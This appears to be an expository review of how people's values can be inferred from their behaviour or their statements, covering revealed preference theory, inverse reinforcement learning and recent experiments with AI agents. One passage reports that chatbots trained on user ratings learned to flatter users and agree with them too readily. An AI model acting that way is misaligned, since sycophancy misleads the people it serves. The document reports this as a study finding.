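Slanting answers towards what others approve of affects a correlation only if some people do it more than others. If everybody rated their own kindness one point too high, their ranking would stay the same. When a study relies on self-reports for both values and behaviour, people who flatter themselves more score higher on both, which inflates the correlation. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* adds that people also want to appear consistent, so their values match their reported behaviour more closely than their real behaviour.

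In Hertz and Krettenauer's data, self-report inflated the correlation between moral identity and behaviour only modestly. The correlation was 0.25 when people reported both themselves, and 0.21 when someone else reported or observed the behaviour. In a trace study, self-flattery lowers the correlation instead, because it distorts the questionnaire answers but not the log of behaviour.

A larger problem is that a person can hold a value but have no occasion to act on it. Van den Berg and colleagues describe four stages between a general value and an act. The person has to notice that the value is at stake, judge which action fits it, decide to put it ahead of other wishes, and act on that decision. If people completed each stage 70% of the time, they would act on the value on only 24% of occasions.

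The same value can also lead to different actions. One person who cares about others will speed to get their mother to hospital, while another who cares just as much will keep to the limit to avoid injuring anyone. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* states that a value may affect behaviour only if something in the situation activates it. In van den Berg and colleagues' first study, 74% of people had looked after nobody in the past year. Many of them may have had no relative or friend who needed care, and a log of their time would look the same as that of someone who refused to help.

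Averaging over many acts removes some of these accidents. Suppose a single act correlates with a value at *r*, and any two acts correlate with each other at *p*. The average of *k* acts then correlates with the value at

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*).

If *r* is 0.15 and *p* is 0.10, ten acts give a correlation of 0.34 and fifty give 0.44. However many acts are averaged, the correlation can't exceed *r*/√*p*, which is 0.47 here. Averaging cancels out causes that differ from one act to the next, such as being in a hurry, but leaves those that persist, such as income, age or having a sick parent. This fits Kalimeri and colleagues' finding that accuracy hardly improved after about 40 websites. Adding a different kind of behaviour would help more than another month of the same kind, because its persistent causes are more likely to be different.

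Single moral acts are a particularly poor guide to a person's values. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments in which people did something good or bad and then had a second chance to act. Sometimes they acted the same way again, and sometimes they switched, as when someone who has just given to charity feels free to be selfish. A program given only the second act would misjudge the people who switched.

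### Two readings of a mismatch

Noise in the questionnaires explains only a small part of the low scores. Stated values correlate with ordinary conduct at around 0.2 even when researchers choose conduct with moral weight. Most website visits have no moral weight, so it isn't surprising that they predict stated values about as weakly. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from a difference between what people say they value and what they do. A correlation can't show which of the two is better evidence, because it is the same whichever measure one treats as the truth.

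Suppose a man gives caring for his family the highest rating on a questionnaire, but his phone records show only two short calls to his ill father in a year. On one reading, the calls are better evidence of his values than the rating. He gives up nothing by ticking a box, and he may want to look good or be mistaken about himself. In some economic games, people are less generous when nobody is watching, which supports this reading.

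On the other reading, his behaviour falls short of a value he really holds. He may work two jobs, or dread the calls and keep putting them off. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* lists money, time and institutions among the constraints that can make people temporarily neglect important values. The people in Yun and colleagues' study who preferred their own questionnaire profile to the one inferred from their chats might explain the mismatch the same way, though their preference is another self-description.

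On the first reading, that his calls show what he values, an assistant that manages his calendar should leave his evenings free for whatever he does instead. On the second, that his calls fall short of his values, it should reserve an hour on Sunday for his father. A developer who trains the assistant only on his past behaviour assumes the first reading, and one who trains it only on his questionnaire assumes the second.

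Evidence from outside the log can help decide between them. One test is to remove an obstacle and see what changes. If he starts calling once his working hours fall, lack of time was probably the reason. If he doesn't, the first reading becomes more likely, although dread would also keep him from calling. It would also help to know whether he regrets the missed calls and whether he would accept a reminder.

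Both readings assume that his values stay fixed while his behaviour varies, which may not be true. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) followed pupils in the early years of elementary school, using their teachers' ratings of how they behaved. Children who were more supportive of others later placed more importance on self-transcendence, and more disciplined children later placed more on conservation. The children's values also influenced their behaviour. A child who starts helping classmates because the teacher asks may come to value helping, and her questionnaire answers from the first month would then not match her behaviour, even though both were accurate.

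## What choices can reveal in theory

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying what people buy without referring to what goes on in their minds. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies someone, but most doubted that anyone could measure it. Samuelson wanted to replace utility with rules about choices that anyone could observe, according to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024). If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket.

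### Choices that don't go in circles

This only works if the purchases don't contradict each other. Suppose coffee costs $1 a cup and tea costs $2, and a woman buys 2 coffees and 4 teas in a week, for $10. She could have bought 4 coffees and 2 teas for $8. The next week the prices swap, and she buys 4 coffees and 2 teas for $10, although her earlier basket would now have cost $8. Each week she turned down the other basket, which would have left her $2 for more drinks. If she always prefers more drinks to fewer, no single ranking of baskets can explain both choices.

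The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such loops of any length. A chain of purchases violates it if the chain leads back to the first basket, each basket was bought when the next one cost no more, and at least one was bought when the next one cost less.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases passes this test exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function fits it, meaning that every basket the shopper bought scores at least as high as anything else they could afford. Hal Varian later helped turn the result into a standard test. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that also constructs the function. For each purchase *t*, a computer looks for a score *u*ₜ and a positive weight *λ*ₜ such that, for every other purchase *s*,

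*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t* − amount spent at *t*).

If the purchases contain no loop, such numbers exist. The utility of any basket is then the lowest value, over all purchases *t*, of

*u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of that basket at the prices of *t* − amount spent at *t*).

Suppose the woman had instead bought 4 coffees and 2 teas in the first week and 2 coffees and 4 teas in the second, for $8 each time. Each week, the other basket would have cost $10, so there is no loop. Setting both scores to 0 and both weights to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The resulting function ranks baskets by the lower of their total costs at the two weeks' prices. For *c* coffees and *t* teas, that is the smaller of *c* + 2*t* and 2*c* + *t*.

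But the function *c* × *t* fits both weeks just as well, and the two functions rank some baskets she has never been offered in different orders. If she could choose between 10 teas with no coffee and 3 of each, the first function would give scores of 10 and 9, so she should take the teas. The second would give 0 and 9, so she should take the mixture. Passing the test therefore shows that some utility function fits her purchases, but it doesn't show which one is hers.

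Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, answers the complaint that the theory predicts too little when people pass the test. He argues that newer methods put tight limits on predictions of how demand will respond to prices. This is a good answer for an economist forecasting tea sales, who can watch people buy the same goods at many prices, but we have no such price record for friendship or honesty.

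The test also depends on an assumption about what people want. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every basket the same score fits any record, including the woman's contradictory purchases. Economists exclude that function by assuming that people prefer more to less. This assumption is reasonable for coffee, but economists don't derive it from the purchases.

Real shoppers often fail the test slightly, and Afriat later proposed a way to measure by how much. The researcher shrinks every budget by the same percentage until the contradiction disappears. In the first example this takes 20%, because with $8 to spend, the woman would have had no money left after buying either rejected basket. The measure gives the size of her inconsistency but doesn't show which of her two purchases was the mistake.

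### Manners, menus and commitment

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that choices can look contradictory even when the person is clear about what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple out of politeness but would have taken it if the basket had also held an orange. She breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, which is that adding an option a person doesn't take should not change what they choose. So does a visitor who would stay for tea with a friend but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

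Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose Erna wants fruit but doesn't want to take the last piece. A log that records only "apple" or "nothing" leaves out her reason for sometimes taking nothing.

Economists can restore consistency by describing the options in more detail, so that "the last apple" and "an apple when there is other fruit" count as different things. But if the description includes everything about the occasion, no two choices ever involve the same options, and no behaviour could count as inconsistent. So someone has to decide that the number of pieces left in the basket matters to Erna and the colour of the tablecloth doesn't, which requires already knowing something about her values.

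Sen also objected to treating choice as a measure of welfare. His 1977 essay *Rational Fools* argues that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which personal welfare is only one. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains that Sen saw commitments as an important part of people's reasons for acting. A nurse may stay late to cover for a colleague, knowing that she would be happier at home. If a scheduling program then gives her more late shifts on the assumption that she enjoys them, it wrongly treats her willingness to stay as evidence that late shifts are good for her.

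The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts that preference and welfare differ but distinguishes them in another way. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defines a preference as a person's ranking of alternatives by everything they consider relevant, including moral commitments. For example, a woman may prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while rightly believing that the result won't affect her own interests. On this definition the nurse does prefer to stay, but her preference doesn't show that staying benefits her, so a program built to satisfy her preferences would give her different shifts from one built to make her better off.

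### Choices and beliefs

Hausman's main argument in *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011) is that, in economists' models, preferences lead to choices only in combination with what people believe. He therefore thinks that economists who equate preference with choice misdescribe what economists do. As an example of this view, he quotes a line from Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that treats "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonymous.

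Beck illustrates the point with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will wrongly expect him to eat it again tomorrow. Beliefs therefore matter even to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Online, people usually choose before they know what they are getting. Suppose a man values reading about a real cure for his illness at 10, reading a hoax at −5, and not clicking at 0. He should click on a headline about a cure whenever he thinks the chance that it is real is above one in three. His click depends on what he believes about the article as well as what he values, so if the article is a hoax, the click is not evidence that he likes hoaxes.

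Experimenters can also use choices to measure beliefs. If the man will bet at even odds that the cure is real, he presumably thinks it more likely than not. But this inference assumes he wants to win the bet, so it uses a known preference to discover a belief.

People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. Hausman gives the example of a two-person game in which one player's move determines the other's options. The first player may care a great deal which of those options the second one takes, but never chooses between them. Similarly, someone may care most about peace in their country, but no app lets them choose it.

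The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended the view that preferences in economics are just patterns of choice. According to Beck, her defence is that choices are economists' main evidence, and that a theory that makes no claims about mental processes applies however people reach their decisions. Beck answers that economists can treat preferences as states of mind and still have a theory that applies this widely, as long as they define those states by what the states do and not by how the brain produces them.

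The dispute hardly matters for forecasting. Beck quotes the economists Bernheim and Rangel on the usual method, which is to fit a utility function to some choices and use it to predict others. Good predictions are enough for a supermarket, but a system that acts on someone's behalf must also identify which of their choices were mistakes. Even full knowledge of people's beliefs might not make this possible. Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that beliefs and preferences together don't determine a choice, so choices would not reveal preferences even if the beliefs were known. Weakness of will would be one reason, since people sometimes prefer one thing, know it is available, and do another.

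### Which choices to trust

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the behavioural economists Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian distinguish revealed preferences, which would explain what someone did, from normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. They name five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: the person accepts a default without actively choosing, the options are complicated, the person has little experience of them, someone is marketing them, or their benefits and drawbacks come at different times. For example, autoplay on a video site can meet all five conditions.

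Bernheim and Rangel wanted to keep choice as the basis of welfare without assuming people are consistent. They separate the options from the ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that affect the choice but shouldn't affect which option is better, such as which one comes first on the screen. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if, under all the conditions that count, the person never takes the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with those conditions, the rule doesn't rank the two.

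This rule avoids guessing at anyone's hidden preferences, but it often gives no answer. Someone who opens celebrity gossip late at night and history on Sunday mornings has chosen each over the other, so the rule can't rank the two. Analysts can get an answer by discarding some choices, such as those made when the person was misinformed or exhausted.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that something outside the theory has to determine which choices to discard. A record of choices doesn't show that a choice made on Sunday morning is more authentic than one made at midnight on Tuesday. They argue that revealed preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. For example, someone who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether they are ambitious or under pressure from their family.

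Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which would also represent why something matters to a person. Such a model could record that a woman looks after her health so that she can be there for her children, whereas a ranking records only that health comes first. But its designers would have to decide which reasons count as values and which as pressure, which is the same kind of judgement made more openly.

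### Preferences that refuse every trade

Utility functions cannot easily represent the preferences of someone who ranks one good above any amount of another. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. A woman with lexicographic preferences for safety over money prefers the safer of two outcomes, and considers the money only if they are equally safe.

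If both goods can come in any quantity, no utility function can represent this ranking. Suppose one did. At each level of safety, she prefers having one dollar to having no money, so there is a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because the safer outcome always has higher utility, whatever the money. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are as many levels of safety as real numbers, and there are more real numbers than fractions.

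In practice, a single scale can work because a program handles a limited range of outcomes. If safety comes in whole steps and the sums never exceed $999, scoring each step as 1,000 points and each dollar as one point puts every outcome in the right order. But if someone offers $5,000, the program will give up a step of safety, which the woman would have refused to do at any price.

The program's designers could not tell from any finite record of purchases that a shopper's preferences are lexicographic. Afriat's theorem covers anyone who always wants a little more of something, including a lexicographic shopper. Any finite record of her purchases will therefore also fit a continuous utility function, under which she would give up at least a tiny amount of safety for enough money. The auction of personal statements described earlier had the same problem, since someone who refuses to sell for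 $100 might accept a higher price or might not sell at any price.

A lexicographic ranking also differs from a moral rule. Someone who ranks the number of promises kept above any amount of money would break one promise to keep two others, but someone who follows a rule against breaking promises would not. Designers can represent the rule by removing forbidden options before the program compares the rest, but only if they already know the rule.

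Some people may have no settled preference ranking to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, influenced by context and wording. If this is right, an observer who infers a precise trade-off between a person's career and family may be measuring the effect of how the question was asked.

### From choices to rewards

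Inverse reinforcement learning extends the economists' question to sequences of actions. In the version that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the observer knows what situations a person can be in, what actions they can take in each, and where each action is likely to lead. The observer then looks for rewards that would make the person's behaviour the best available.

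A reward function that gives every outcome zero always fits the person's behaviour but is useless, because it makes all behaviour equally good, just as a constant utility function fits every shopper. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This narrows down the possible reward functions, but only by adding a criterion that doesn't come from the behaviour.

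Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking of options unchanged. They add that other ambiguity can be resolved by observing the person in new surroundings. For example, a commuter who always takes the coast road may like the sea or may want to get to work early. If the council opens a faster road inland, the route the commuter takes over the next few mornings will show which, provided that they choose the best route for what they want.

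People don't always choose the best route, so researchers replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. In this model the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. For two options, A and B, this gives

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = *β* × (value of A − value of B).

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option, from 0 for someone choosing at random to very large for someone who almost never errs. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. As long as *β* is positive, the option someone picks more often is the one they value more.

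AI developers rely heavily on this approach, and many train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, using a closely related formula. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They drew the papers from those citing four well-known works, at least three of which train models on human preferences or feedback, so the sample probably overstates how common this is in the field.

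### A reader who opens outrage 70% of the time

Suppose a news app repeatedly offers a man an outraged post and a thoughtful essay, and he opens the post 70% of the time. The log-odds of his choosing the post are ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The table gives four explanations, on a scale where *β* is 1 for an ordinary chooser. A positive difference in value means the post is worth more to him than the essay.

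| Explanation | Difference in value | What happens when he chooses | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes outrage more | 0.85 | He follows his preference, with some noise | 0.85 |
| He prefers the essay but acts on impulse | −0.50 | An impulse adds 1.35 towards outrage | 0.85 |
| He systematically picks the worse option | −0.85 | The sign of his preference is reversed (*β* = −1) | 0.85 |
| He clicks from habit | Any | A habit worth 0.85 operates whatever he values | 0.85 |

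All four predict that he will open outrage 70% of the time tomorrow, so watching him for longer doesn't help to choose between them. The app's estimate of the log-odds would be accurate to within about 0.14 after 1,000 choices and about 0.014 after 100,000, but it still wouldn't show how much of the total was preference.

Which explanation is right matters once the app starts choosing for him. It should show him more outrage if he likes it, but the essay if he is acting on impulse. If he is acting on impulse and the app always shows him outrage, he loses 0.5 every time. That is worse than choosing for himself, when he loses 0.5 on 70% of occasions, an average of 0.35.

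### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would work for inferring a person's values from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and tries to find the right pair.

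Without further assumptions, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway, like the man's habit in the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to this limit:

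- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- Whatever the person does is exactly what they want at that moment, and the planner simply picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever the person does is what they least want, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of a person is much longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's preferences would need to separate this effect from their taste for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that every sensible account is complicated, but they don't prove it.

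Their other result doesn't depend on that conjecture. If we take any sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, the behaviour is identical and the program is longer only by the instructions for the two reversals. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer was the shortest program.

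An AI system can't remove the danger by acting cautiously either. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, some reward function would make the loss at least half the worst possible, and the person's behaviour alone can't rule that function out.

We have good reason to dismiss the reversed person as unrealistic, since someone who reliably chose the worse option would soon walk in front of a bus, but this relies on our already knowing that people don't want to be hit by buses. Evolution shaped how people make decisions, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we could use this to work out what people want, without assuming anything about their values, only if human goals were roughly the same as what evolution selects for, which they are not.

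Ruling out the reversed person still doesn't settle whether the news reader likes outrage or is drawn to it by impulse. Most people have experienced both. These two ordinary explanations make the result worrying, more than the absurd ones do.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a system can't learn values from behaviour alone, but they don't conclude that learning values is impossible. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A designer can give a system some of these assumptions and let it learn the rest from data.

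### Building in a model of error

The most direct response is to assume that people make particular errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who estimated people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards gain extra appeal as they get closer. Someone with this bias chooses the essay for tomorrow but the outrage for now. A model that includes the bias can explain both choices with the same preferences, while the ordinary noisy-choice model has to treat one of them as a random mistake.

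This fits more of the evidence, but the theorem still applies. Suppose that when the man chooses his reading a day ahead, he picks the essay 62% of the time, a log-odds of 0.5 in its favour. The impulse explanation predicts this if impulses have no effect a day in advance. But he may enjoy outrage and choose the essay in advance because he likes to think of himself as a serious reader. To decide between these explanations, the designer has to assume that people make fewer mistakes when they plan ahead. Many people would accept that assumption for news but not for holidays, where careful planning may rule out things a person would enjoy on impulse.

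Researchers can also learn the errors from tasks in which they already know what people want. Suppose an experimenter gives the man two headlines, one furious and one plain, and tells him that both lead to the same article. If he picks the furious one 79% of the time, a log-odds of 1.35, the headline must be the reason, because the article is the same either way. Subtracting 1.35 from the 0.85 in his ordinary browsing leaves −0.5, a preference for the essay.

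The subtraction also assumes that the headline pulls equally hard when the articles differ, and that its pull is a distraction rather than part of what he enjoys. Armstrong and Mindermann call one early attempt to learn people's errors promising. It starts by assuming that people are close to noisily rational, then adjusts the planner to fit what they do. This starting point makes reversed or habit-driven planners unlikely, which is a mild normative assumption.

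Researchers can also use evidence other than choices. Beck notes that psychological studies, brain research and people's reports could all help determine what someone prefers, and that if preferences are states of mind, the stricter versions of revealed preference theory exclude this evidence for no good reason. The simplest test of the impulse explanation is to ask the man whether he wishes he read less outrage. His answer also needs interpreting, because he may be embarrassed. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

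### How much a wrong model of error matters

Since every method depends on some assumption about error, designers need to know how much a slightly wrong assumption would mislead them. In the example, a mistake about the impulse changes the inferred preference by the same amount. If the true impulse is 1.35 and the designer assumes 1.00, the inferred preference for the essay shrinks from 0.50 to 0.15, and the app still correctly recommends the essay. If the designer assumes 0.80, the app infers a slight preference for outrage and wrongly recommends that instead. The recommendation changes once the assumed impulse falls below 0.85, so a rough estimate is enough when it is far from 0.85.

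Small errors matter more when a habit is strong. Near 50%, a change of 0.9 percentage points in how often someone picks an option changes the log-odds by only about 0.04. Between 99% and 99.9%, the same change adds 2.3. If a man opens a betting app on 99.9% of evenings and a designer's model is wrong about a handful of evenings in a thousand, its estimate of how much he values betting can be badly wrong.

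In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved more generally that small errors in the model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Improving models of human error is therefore worthwhile even if nobody can perfect them.

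Errors in the same direction accumulate here too, as they did when language models kept mistaking tradition for conformity. If the same impulse drives the man's clicks every evening, a system that assumes his errors are random counts each click as further evidence that he values outrage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that a system with the wrong model of someone's rewards can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. This is a particular problem for an assistant that asks its user only when it is unsure, because it will have stopped asking after watching the man for a year.

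## Paid experiments: telling an AI agent what one wants or showing it

The man who opens outrage posts every evening could tell the app that he wants essays. The designer then wouldn't have to guess which clicks were mistakes, but instructions only work if people can put what they want into words. A traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may end up with a very long layover because they didn't think to rule it out. Ellis and Huang (2026) give this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* and test whether people do better by writing instructions or by letting the agent see their past choices.

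### The lottery experiment

Participants, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar lotteries on their behalf. They could consult their earlier choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices, for which the researchers had changed the amounts or the odds.

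For each person, the researchers set up two agents, both running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One received the first 13 choices and the other received the instructions, and each predicted the person's new choices.

A random draw picked one lottery for each participant's bonus, either from their own new choices or from choices an agent had made for them, so bad instructions could cost them money. Participants didn't know that their new choices would be used to score the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices fit what they had written. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang dropped six whose instructions contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text in, leaving 267. They earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5.

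| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's "easy" choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent shown a person's choices did better than the agent given instructions, by a statistically solid but small margin of less than half a choice out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. Instructions added six percentage points to that, and choices added nine. The two informed agents disagreed on a quarter of the new choices. Each choice had only two options, so one of them was always right when they disagreed, and a three-point lead means the agent shown the choices was right in about 56% of those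 cases.

Two choices between closely matched lotteries, or two from the pairs designed to catch departures from standard theory, did as well as a person's whole set of instructions. Choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, were less informative because nearly everyone chose alike.

The economic model assumes that people have a fixed attitude to risk and make random errors, much like the noisy-choice model in inverse reinforcement learning. It predicted as well as Claude did from the same choices, so predicting from those choices took no special ability.

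Some of the nine-point gain may not come from knowing the individual. If Claude's initial estimate of how much risk people in general will take is wrong, anybody's choices would help correct it. Giving the agent a stranger's 13 choices would show how much of the gain depends on the person's own choices, but Ellis and Huang's main analysis has no such comparison.

### Why the choices won

Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap mostly reflects people's difficulty in writing down their preferences. Their main evidence is that instructions Claude wrote from each person's choices reached 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for the choices themselves. Text can therefore carry the information in those choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. People used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while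 Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did.

This comparison favours Claude's text, because Claude was describing people's choices and its text was tested against more choices of the same kind. People may instead have described how they wanted to choose, or how they thought they should. Someone who writes "don't gamble" and then gambles gets a low score for their instructions, whether the instructions were badly written or sincere.

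Ellis and Huang's regression predicts that the gap between the two agents, in either direction, shrinks from 16 points when a person's instructions have nothing in common with Claude's to about 8 points when the two texts are as similar as possible. This is weaker than their claim that the gap essentially closes as the texts become more similar. Similarity explains only 1.3% of the variation in the gap.

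Other experiments do suggest that people leave things out when they say what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but accepted one ending in ".edu" a few minutes later. People may also assume that an agent will fill the gaps as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants paid to predict a language model's average choice gave answers much closer to the average human choice than to the model's.

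People also differ in how well they instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for agents that bargained for them, and found that some agents served their users' goals much better than others. If such agents become common, people who write poor instructions will get worse deals, and agents that learn from people's choices could help them most.

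### Who was better served by which

The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the one with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Thirteen choices per person are too few to tell whether about a quarter of people should write instructions instead. If everybody were alike, with the agents disagreeing at random on a quarter of the choices and the one with the choices right in 56% of those cases, chance alone would produce a split of about 47%, 31% and 22%. That is close to what Ellis and Huang observed.

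They did find one difference between people that looks more systematic. Six of the 13 pairs tested expected utility theory, the theory that people weight the value of each prize by its probability. For example, someone might choose between $6 for certain and an 80% chance of $8 (the amounts are invented). Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $8. According to the theory, anyone who took the certain $6 should also take the 25% chance of $6, because dividing both weighted values by four doesn't change which is larger, but many people switch to the $8.

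Three quarters of participants showed at least one of four possible reversals of this general kind. For those who showed none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 for choices, so for people with all four, choices were about seven points more accurate. Careless answering also produces reversals and would explain why both agents did worse, but it wouldn't obviously explain why instructions lost more accuracy. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but not describe.

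Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but they overestimated the difference between the two. The low success rate does not necessarily mean that participants knew themselves poorly, because if luck largely decided which agent did better over 13 choices, even someone who knew themselves very well could not have predicted it.

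When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar. But GPT-5.4 reached 71% with instructions it wrote itself, no better than with people's own, and 74% with instructions written by Claude. An AI system can therefore also describe someone's choices badly.

The two models also handled conflicting evidence differently. Given both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A person who provides both therefore doesn't control which one the model follows. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference between the models to their training, but didn't test this.

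### Emails, stories and chatbot answers

Outside lotteries, what people say they want has also been a weak guide to what they choose. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that survey answers about reading tastes were of limited use in modelling which short literary texts people preferred.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have AI draft. Participants chose mainly by how much effort an email would take to write, but afterwards ranked urgency as the most important factor. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted every factor equally and 61.3% for one based on their behaviour.

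Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Urgency ranked only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Participants also seemed keener on help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones. If urgency makes people want help with some emails but not others, its average effect could be zero even if it matters a great deal.

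How well people's statements predict their ratings depends on how specific the statements are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as creativity, and then rated real answers. Those who put a quality first tended to prefer models that other participants considered strong on it, but their stated priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded concrete features such as length. Their requests did predict this, as people who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. "Keep it under a hundred words" is therefore likely to be more useful to an assistant than "be concise and helpful".

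Two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of its participants for *PRISM-X*. Each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one on everybody's earlier ratings and another on those ratings with an adjustment for the individual. A third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was an ordinary model. After the first answer, people preferred the individually adjusted model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everybody's ratings 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%.

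Answer length may explain most of behaviour's apparent advantage over words here. The model with the description gave the shortest answers, people liked long ones, and allowing for length removed most of its disadvantage. Adjusting the model to the individual also added little. On a 100-point scale, people rated the individually adjusted model only 1.5 points above the one trained on everybody. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in the original data, where personal information improved the prediction of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

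As a side effect of learning from ratings, the two trained models flattered people more and agreed with them too readily. People gave higher ratings to conversations in which a model did this, even after the researchers controlled for length. The models had correctly learned what people reward, but the ratings can't show whether people want to be flattered.

AI-written summaries could combine the two kinds of information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a person's past ratings into a short description of their values. On tasks such as judging hate speech, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. A person can read such a description and object to it, which is hard to do with a list of 13 lotteries.

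### What a test with moral stakes would need

Ellis and Huang's experiment is the best evidence so far that an AI agent can learn what someone wants from their behaviour, because it compared the same people's choices and instructions, with money at stake, and tested whether the agent could predict new choices. But the choices were all about small sums and risk, and the experiment scored the agent on predicting the next choice without asking participants which of their choices they stood by.

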